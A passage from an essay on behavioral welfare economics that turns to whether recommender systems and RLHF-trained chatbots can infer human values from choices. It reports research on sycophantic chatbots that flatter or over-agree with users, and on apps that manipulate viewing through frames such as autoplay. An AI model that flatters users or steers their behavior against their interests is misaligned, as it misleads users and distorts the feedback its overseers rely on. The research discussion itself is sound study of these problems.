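Sugden nevertheless groups Bernheim and Rangel with the purifiers, because their method ranks two options only when the accepted choices agree across frames. Thoma defends them, arguing that anyone who appeals to hidden preferences faces a dilemma. If the preferences are in people's minds, everyone whose choices are inconsistent is acting against their own better judgment, which is implausible because people who choose the certain $500,000 in one problem and the 10% chance of $2.5 million in the other don't seem weak-willed. If the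 preferences are only hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants now, as in the example about reading.

Thoma avoids this problem by starting from what people already want and treating their preferences as conclusions they draw from it. Joe wants his food to be tasty and he wants to be healthy. These desires are vague, and there may be no single correct way to weigh them against each other, so he may weigh them one way when he sees cake and another way when he sees fruit without making a mistake either time. Thoma concludes that economists who accept that some comparisons have no answer can defer to people's own interests without inventing a complete ranking for them.

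This reply answers the charge that Bernheim relies on an inner agent, but it assumes that Joe's underlying desires stay the same from one display to the next. Perhaps the sight of cake makes him care more about taste, rather than changing how he weighs taste against health. The analyst would then have to ask which strength of desire is really his, so the original problem about his preferences would return for the desires underlying them.

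Thoma's answer also gives the director no guidance. If neither dessert is better for Joe by his own standards, she could choose the order at random, but most cafeteria directors would want a better reason for putting the fruit first.

### Rules of thumb about what is good for people

In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) rejects the "inner Econ", named after Thaler and Sunstein's word for the perfectly rational people of economic theory. He had endorsed preference purification ten years earlier.

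Hausman describes a friend, Mary, who is nearly diabetic and takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a Tuesday dinner party. On Wednesday she feels sluggish and wishes she had more self-control. Hausman contrasts her with Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. Gertrude's mistake is easy to explain because she would have refused the wine if she had known, but Mary knew what she was eating. Mary may think that Wednesday's regret expresses who she really is, but Hausman allows that she could be wrong. She may be an epicure who hasn't shaken off an ascetic upbringing, and a policymaker is in no position to find out whether she is.

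Hausman therefore stops looking for Mary's true preferences and relies on rules of thumb about what is prudent for most people, though not everyone. Eating healthier food is usually good for people, so the director should put the fruit first. She can't know whether this helps Joe, but it will do little harm and probably benefit many customers. Hausman supports automatic enrollment in retirement plans for similar reasons. Many workers have no fixed preference about enrolling and may come to prefer whichever option is the default.

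The argument depends on a claim about what is good for people that doesn't come from their choices, in this case the rule of thumb that fruit is better for them than cake. Joe may be an exception who would get more out of the cake. This matters little if the fruit is only displayed in front of the cake, because he can reach past it. A tax or a ban would hurt the exceptions more. A government also can't use the rule of thumb to decide how high to set a tax, because the rule doesn't specify how much better the fruit is.

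*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) judges people's choices by the plans they make on the basis of their values. Mary had committed herself to a diet, so by this standard the mousse was a mistake. If Joe has no plan about dessert, the standard doesn't apply to him. The standard also favors the view people take when planning, which is hard to justify in general, as the example of the traveler who preferred cafés to museums showed.

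Sunstein now gives people's own judgment a more limited role. He proposes a working presumption that regulators should respect choices that mainly affect the chooser, provided she is well informed and reasonably free of behavioral biases. Suppose a driver turns down a $75 package of safety features that includes a rear-view camera. She may not know how much the camera helps, or she may be too optimistic about her driving. If she understands the risk and would still rather have the $75, the presumption is that regulators should respect her choice. But Sunstein would let a regulator override even an informed choice if it made someone's life go badly enough, for example by causing an early death for little benefit.

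This presumption is useful when people lack information. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) defends the related view that people are well off to the extent that they get what they would prefer if informed. Either view can explain Gertrude's mistake without an inner agent, because a single warning would have changed her mind. Joe's case is harder. If following the display is a bias, he is biased under both displays and makes no unbiased choice for the regulator to respect. If it isn't a bias, the regulator should respect both of his choices.

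### Valuing opportunity

*Paternalism after Behavioral Economics* describes three responses to the evidence that people choose badly. Some writers favor mandates and bans, others favor nudges, and antipaternalists would at most help people become better at choosing. Sugden belongs with the antipaternalists, but he also wants economists to stop judging policies by how well they satisfy preferences.

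His opportunity criterion, which he defends in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, ranks one set of options open to a person, S, above another, T, if S contains everything in T and at least one more option. By this criterion, the director improves Joe's position if she adds soup to the counter and worsens it if she removes the cake, but changing the order of the dishes does neither.

Opportunity can be valuable to people whose preferences are unstable. In *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*, Sugden argues that people can value markets for letting them get what they want and are willing to pay for, whether or not those wants are rational. Joe can be glad that the cafeteria sells both desserts without knowing which he will want tomorrow. Sugden asks him to think of himself as responsible for all his actions, past and future, including those he now wishes he had not taken.

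Sugden also addresses his advice to the citizens who have to live under the rules, not to a planner who wants to improve their lives. Brioni (2025), in *Classical Liberalism and Behavioural Economics*, interprets this as the contractarian case for markets, updated with a more realistic picture of how people behave. The contractarian case justifies institutions by agreement among the people they govern.

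The criterion's drawback is clearest when people regret how they used an opportunity. If Mary's host had left the mousse in the kitchen, Mary would have had fewer options, so she would have been worse off by the criterion. She can accept responsibility for her second helping and still wish the mousse had stayed in the kitchen, but the criterion gives that wish no weight. Ignoring such a wish may be tolerable when it concerns a dessert, but it is harder to accept when someone loses his savings at a casino and wishes it had turned him away.

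*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026) raises a similar problem about marketing. A baker putting her nicest desserts in the window seems harmless, but a supermarket releasing a scent to change shoppers' moods seems more like manipulation, particularly if the shoppers don't know about it. Both leave people's options unchanged, and Sugden's approach gives no decisive way to distinguish them.

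The criterion also leaves many ordinary policies unranked. Suppose Joe has $10 and a soda costs $2. The government adds a $1 tax to each soda and gives him $1 in compensation. If he buys no soda, he now has $11 instead of $10. If he buys one, he has $8 left either way. If he buys two, he has $5 left instead of $6. Neither set of options contains the other, so the criterion doesn't determine whether the policy is good for him. The formulas for corrective taxes do, but only because they assume we know what a soda is worth to him.

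Thoma thinks Sugden's critique doesn't justify such a large change, since it doesn't undermine Bernheim and Rangel's method. But in Joe's case, neither approach determines which dessert should come first.

### Happiness reports and brain signals

An analyst might try to settle the question by measuring how Joe feels. Infante and colleagues warn that reports of well-being can depend on context just as choices do. When people judge their lives as a whole, they give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. They might therefore report a different level of happiness after answering survey questions about health than after answering questions about food.

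Daniel Kahneman proposed avoiding such distortions by recording how people feel from moment to moment and adding up the results. Suppose Joe rates his feelings from 0 to 10 every minute for an hour. With cake, he reports 9 for the first ten minutes and 4 for the next 50, for a total of 290. With fruit, he reports 5 throughout, for a total of 300. The fruit has the higher total, but that evening Joe remembers the cake as the better lunch.

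The analyst can't decide between Joe's total and his memory without a view about which matters more. More accurate ratings wouldn't settle this, since the total and the memory could both be accurate. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that the rule of adding up moments comes from the theorist, even though the ratings come from Joe. Kahneman later gave more weight to how satisfied people are when they look back on their lives.

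Brain signals are further still from a measure of welfare. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, examines what they can contribute. One well-studied signal comes from neurons that release dopamine. Their activity resembles a prediction error in models of learning:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward a person has just received, V is how much reward she expects from her situation, and γ here is the weight she gives to the future, not the price-metric bias. Suppose a slice of cake gives Joe a reward of 10 and he expects nothing afterwards. If the cake is a surprise, V(now) is 0 and the signal is 10. Once he has learned to expect it, V(now) is 10 and the signal is 0. The cake is as good as before, so an analyst who took the signal as a measure of welfare would wrongly conclude that it had become worthless to him.

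Neural evidence can still help to explain a choice. In one model that Zhu discusses, a person acts on a mixture of long-run and short-run utility:

λ × long-run utility + (1 − λ) × short-run utility.

Suppose cake has a long-run utility of 2 and a short-run utility of 10, while fruit has 6 and 4. If λ is 0.8, fruit scores 5.6 and cake 3.6, so Joe takes the fruit. If the sight of cake lowers λ to 0.3, cake scores 7.6 and fruit 4.6, so he takes the cake. A brain scan might show that λ falls when the cake comes first. But to call the cake a mistake, the analyst must also claim that long-run utility is the right measure of Joe's welfare, which the scan can't show.

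Zhu therefore sets four conditions for using neural data in welfare analysis. The signal must reliably track a quantity in the model. The analyst must rule out rival models with different welfare implications, or at least acknowledge them. The analyst must also state and defend a standard of welfare. Finally, anyone using the data for policy must consider issues such as privacy and fairness.

When these conditions hold, brain data could distinguish between some models that predict the same choices, such as the temptation and attention models of the shopper who switches snacks. The data add nothing if other evidence has already established the size of the bias. The British government justified its Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 without neural measurements.

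### The values an analyst has to supply

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that economists should be explicit about the values behind their standard of welfare. They distinguish three:

- **Normative individualism.** One option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it over the other in at least one frame. If she would choose it in every frame, it is better.
- **Normative context-independence.** The ranking of options by her welfare is the same in every frame.
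- **Consumer sovereignty.** In each frame, the option she chooses there is the better one for her.

If frames never affected choices, normative individualism would imply both consumer sovereignty and context-independence. Joe's choices bring those two values into conflict. He chooses whichever of cake and fruit comes first, so consumer sovereignty implies that the order determines which is better for him, while context-independence doesn't allow the ranking to change. Thaler and Sunstein keep context-independence, and Sugden keeps sovereignty. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the conflict by ranking options only when the accepted choices agree. Normative individualism doesn't help to decide between these positions, because Joe chooses each dessert in one of the frames.

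Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose weakening consumer sovereignty to what they call consumer autonomy, under which an analyst can defer to a choice only if the chooser knows about the irrelevant features that influence it. The director could put up a sign saying that people tend to take whatever comes first. If Joe reads it and still takes the cake, the analyst has more reason to accept his choice. The chooser also has to accept the influence, since Mary might know that the sight of mousse tempts her and wish that it didn't.

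This would let governments act without guessing at anyone's true preferences, and it would distinguish the supermarket's hidden scent from the baker's window. But Mary may accept the influence of the mousse on Tuesday and reject it on Wednesday. Asking people to pick the frame they trust has the same problem. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want people to compare the views they take in different contexts, which might lead Mary to a settled opinion but isn't guaranteed to.

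Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can infer welfare from behavior without assumptions about what people ought to care about. The analyst has to decide how to divide up the options, which preferences count, how preferences lead to choices, what the social setting makes possible, and how satisfying a preference relates to what a person experiences. People may also have no experience of a new option, so their choices can't yet show what it would be like for them. Kolmar concludes that revealed-preference welfare economists claim to defer to people's own attitudes, but in practice rely on claims about what is good for people regardless of their attitudes.

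Joe's case supports the first part of this. Before the analyst can say that Joe contradicted himself, she has to decide that cake at the front of the counter and cake at the back are the same option. But she needn't base that decision on a theory of what is good for him. She could ask him whether the position matters to him. If he says it doesn't and she trusts that answer over his choices at the counter, she is making a value judgment about which of his attitudes should count. That is different from claiming that fruit is good for him whatever he thinks.

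## Can an AI system treat a model of human choice as a model of human values?

Software developers face the same question about whose choices to trust. A video app picks what to play next based on what people have watched, and companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Such systems need a descriptive model, which predicts what people choose, and a value model, which ranks outcomes by how good they are for the person. Developers often use one model for both. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) notes that developers train recommender systems to predict clicks and views, assuming that behavior is a useful guide to what users want.

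Suppose Leo's app offers him short videos or a documentary. At night he plays the short videos nine times out of ten, but when he picks the next evening's viewing, he chooses the documentary eight times out of ten.

### From behavior to values

To infer values from behavior, a program needs an observation model, a rule that links the two. The usual rule assumes that people choose better options more often but make random errors. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

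e^(α × value),

where α measures how reliably the person picks what is better. If α is zero, she chooses at random. The program then looks for the values that best explain the record.

With two options and α set to 1, the difference in value is the logarithm of the odds. Short videos come out ahead by 2.2 in Leo's nightly choices, and the documentary comes out ahead by 1.4 in his plans. If the program pools ten choices of each kind, short videos account for 11 of the 20 and come out ahead by only 0.2. Pooling treats the conflict between his nightly choices and his plans as noise, so Leo appears nearly indifferent even though he has a clear preference in each setting. If the app records every night but hardly any plans, the program will instead infer that he much prefers short videos.

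Chatbot developers use a similar rule in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a program infers a score for each answer, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high scores. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that the method assumes raters choose rationally and in line with their long-term objectives.

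### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the program can't learn both Leo's values and his errors from his behavior alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores possible actions, and a planner, which includes the person's biases and turns those scores into behavior. The program observes only the resulting behavior.

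The first three rows below apply their examples to Leo's usual choices, and the other two are more realistic.

| Planner | Reward | What is best for Leo at night |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest score | 1 for what he does, 0 for anything else | Short videos |
| Picks the lowest score | −1 for what he does, 0 for anything else | The documentary |
| Follows a fixed rule | 0 for everything | Nothing is better than anything else |
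| Plans well, gives in to temptation at night | Higher for documentaries | The documentary |
| Chooses well at night, plans too high-mindedly | Higher for short videos | Short videos |

Every row predicts the same choices. Economists know this problem from the person who always takes the worst option on one ranking, and they dismiss her as absurd. A program has no common sense to dismiss her with, but it could prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why that fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation:

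1. Any explanation that fits Leo gives his behavior in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward. Describing his behavior therefore takes little more code than the simplest explanation.
2. Given his behavior, a few more lines of code produce any of the first three rows.
3. Those three rows are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost no code. A sensible explanation is therefore about as simple as its opposite.

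Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is longer than the first three, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. They present this as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. A program's length also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but only by building the answer into it.

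More data wouldn't help, since the argument already assumes that the program knows exactly what Leo does in every situation. Not knowing his values can lead to a large loss. If one option is worth 1 to him and the other −1, but the app doesn't know which is which, always playing the same one might lose 2 relative to the better one. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which the worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

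They conclude that developers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they make mistakes. A developer would have to assume either that Leo gives in to temptation at night or that he is too high-minded when he plans.

### Writing the biases in

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, add specific biases to the observation model. They mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict his smoking well and still fail to identify what he values. In their model, people may have false beliefs, and may divide the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. The program infers values, beliefs and k together.

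In one test, a simulated person eats at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian café once. A program that allows only for random errors infers that she prefers donuts. A program that also allows for temptation, which can explain the donuts, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. That probability is only slightly better than even, and it depends on the assumed rate of random errors.

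They also asked 120 people to explain similar behavior, and temptation got the highest ratings. These people had already seen signs that the person liked the café. Their agreement shows that the program's assumptions are natural ones to make about others, but not that those assumptions are correct.

The same model can explain Leo's choices. Suppose short videos give him 7 units of value that evening, while the documentary gives him 2 that evening and 8 the next day. With a k of 1, the documentary is worth 2 + 8/2 = 6 to him that evening, so he plays the short videos. A day ahead, the short videos are worth 7/2 = 3.5 and the documentary 2/2 + 8/3, or about 3.7, so he plans to watch the documentary. Without discounting, the short videos total 7 and the documentary 10, so the program reports that documentaries are better for him.

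But suppose Leo doesn't discount at all, the documentary gives him only 4 the next day, and he imagines it will give him 8 when he plans. He makes the same choices, because he compares 7 with 6 at night and 7 with 10 in advance, but short videos are better for him. A program could include both explanations and report a probability for each. With only these choices as data, the probabilities would depend on the programmer's initial assumptions. Ignoring the discounting when adding up his welfare is also an assumption, the same one economists make when they use the long-run criterion.

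### Longer sessions and unhappier users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform can harm its users even if it only wants to make them happy. In their model, each user has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. Each video is worth v on average to the deliberate side until that side has had enough, and takes time worth W. After each video, the deliberate side wants another with probability q. The impulsive side wants another with probability p, and when it does, the next video plays before the deliberate side can stop it. They call p the content's "moreishness". On average,

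videos per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the videos the user wanted, and the second covers those that followed. A user who expects a negative benefit doesn't visit. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| q | p | Videos per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
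| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A session of ten videos can be worth 10 to the user or nothing, and the platform can't tell which from session length. Suppose it keeps making its videos more moreish, which raises p, because sessions keep getting longer. Sessions are longest when p reaches 5/6, but at that point a visit is worth nothing to the user. If p rises any further, users suddenly quit.

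Moreish content isn't always bad. If the value of a video also rises with p, say to 2 + 0.8p, the net benefit increases from 5 to 6 as p rises to 0.5, then falls. A platform needs to know which kind of content it has. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they wanted to stay, or checking whether they leave as soon as the app suggests a break. They acknowledge that interpreting the response to a break requires some prior view of what breaks do. They also count only the deliberate side in their measure of welfare, so they assume that Leo's plans are the better guide.

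### Raters who like to be agreed with

Chatbot users give opinions as well as clicks, but they may favor an answer for reasons other than its quality. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one. When they picked one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

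If these people wanted to feel understood, they may have chosen well. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users prefer flattering chatbots even though the flattery can worsen their judgment, and *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users seldom notice the flattery. A user who mistakes it for an honest assessment misunderstands what she is choosing, which is a characterization failure. This doesn't apply to users who recognize the flattery and enjoy it.

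The ratings look the same in both cases. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this for comparisons that depend on three things:

log odds = default + attention × difference in value.

Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an accurate one 80% of the time, which gives log odds of 1.39. They might pay full attention, have no default, and value the agreeable answer 1.39 more than the accurate one. Or they might value the accurate answer 2 more, but pay half attention and have a default of 2.39 in favor of agreement. Hiring more raters would make the 80% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

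*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds a similar problem with users who learn more readily from good news than from bad. A biased user can behave exactly like an unbiased one in an environment with different rewards, so the paper argues for changing what users experience and seeing how they respond. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the existing ratings but lets α vary among them, so that a rating with a low α counts for less. This improved the learned rewards even when bias detection was imperfect. But somebody still has to specify what counts as a bias, so this method also relies on a normative assumption.

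### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

Leo may wish he weren't drawn to short videos. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommenders can't infer such wishes from behavior, so platforms have to ask users about them. Platforms have begun to do this, using answers to survey questions such as "Is this worth your time" to train their ranking systems (*Bonsai*, 2025).

People may have useful knowledge about what they will like. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own film ratings better than recommender systems do. The paper also cites evidence that showing someone a predicted rating pulls her own rating toward it, so ratings can depend on the frame too.

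Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter. They showed 806 users the top ten tweets chosen by the platform's engagement algorithm and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred those from the latest ten (by 0.18 standard deviations).

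The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from having fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. The simulation could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with more to choose from might get different results.

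How people are asked what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, and 29% preferred the baseline feed. When participants filled in a form instead, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Compass* (2026), people who were prompted to reflect while they scrolled felt more in control of their feeds, but there wasn't clear evidence that they considered their time better spent.

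In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young Americans to design a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants found their feeds more satisfying than one that maximized engagement, but they were judging their own work. The study also excluded volunteers whose behavior matched what they said they wanted.

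A much larger experiment shows that ranking feeds for something other than engagement isn't enough by itself. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of thousands of social media users for up to six months, using five rankings that researchers thought would benefit society. Hostility between supporters of different parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Users reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. Because the rankings reflected researchers' judgments, the results provide little evidence about feeds that follow users' own stated wishes.

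### What the economic methods would add

A developer could start by declaring a welfare-relevant domain, which means stating which of Leo's choices count as evidence of his values, and why. If an app records what Leo does at night and ignores what he planned to do, its developer has already chosen a domain without justifying it.

The declaration matters more for an app than for an economist studying old records, because the app controls the frames. If it plays the next video automatically, it helps produce the behavior it then learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI system manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where their behavior serves them badly. A developer could guard against this by not counting extra viewing as evidence of value when a new feature, such as autoplay, caused it.

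The developer could then use checks of understanding to remove some choices from the domain. Suppose Leo opens the app expecting to watch five short videos, but his history shows he usually watches nine. The app could show him this history and offer the choice again. If he now picks the documentary, his earlier choice meets both of Bernheim's conditions for a mistake. If he still wants the short videos, the developer has no reason to discard his earlier choice. A chatbot company could similarly tell raters which claims in an answer are false and let them compare again. These checks will miss some errors, as they did in the experiments on gambles.

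If Leo's nights and plans both pass the checks, the developer can report bounds. The documentary is worth between −2.2 and 1.4 relative to short videos, so his choices don't rank the two. The app could then offer him both, and choose for him only when his nights and plans favor the same one. Some existing methods already look for every plausible reward function instead of one, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes. These methods need assumptions to narrow the set, because every reward function is plausible without them.

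These bounds are also harder to use than bounds in dollars. They come from the odds of each choice, which depend on both what Leo values and how reliably he chooses. If he taps more carelessly at night, the two ends of the range aren't on the same scale. The developer would need a common measure, such as what Leo would pay for the documentary, to decide whether it is worth a higher license fee.

### When a predictive model is enough

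None of this is necessary if people's errors are random. Suppose Leo always prefers the documentary but taps the wrong button one time in 20. The usual observation model describes him well, and with enough data the program will rank his options correctly.

Small systematic errors may also be harmless. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most

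(2/c) × D,

where D measures how far people's actual behavior is from the behavior the model predicts, and c measures how sharply behavior distinguishes one reward function from another. Halving D therefore halves the maximum error, so better models of behavior should lead to better estimates of values.

Suppose Leo's plans express his true values, so that with only random errors he would pick the documentary 80% of the time. If a small bias lowers that to 75% at night, D is about 0.007. At his actual rate of 10%, D is about 1.15, and the maximum error is roughly 155 times as large for the same c.

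The proof requires behavior to respond smoothly to rewards, so making an option more valuable can't first turn people away from it and then attract them back. Hong and colleagues show that without this condition, even a tiny bias can ruin the inference if it affects exactly the actions that the program observes. They consider this unlikely in practice, and their tests with simulated biases and with people playing a moon-landing game support that view. An earlier paper, *Human irrationality* (2021), found that programs did badly when they treated systematic biases as random errors, and better when they modeled the biases correctly.

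A predictive model is therefore probably good enough for suggesting a route to work, where people usually want the fastest one and a mistake does little harm. It is also enough when the developer only needs a forecast, such as how many people will be watching at nine o'clock. It is a poor guide to what Leo should see at night, because his choices reverse depending on when he is asked.

The proof also assumes that only one reward function fits the data, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. D compares Leo's behavior with what the model would predict given his true values, so a developer who has only Leo's viewing history can't calculate D or tell whether Leo's errors are small.
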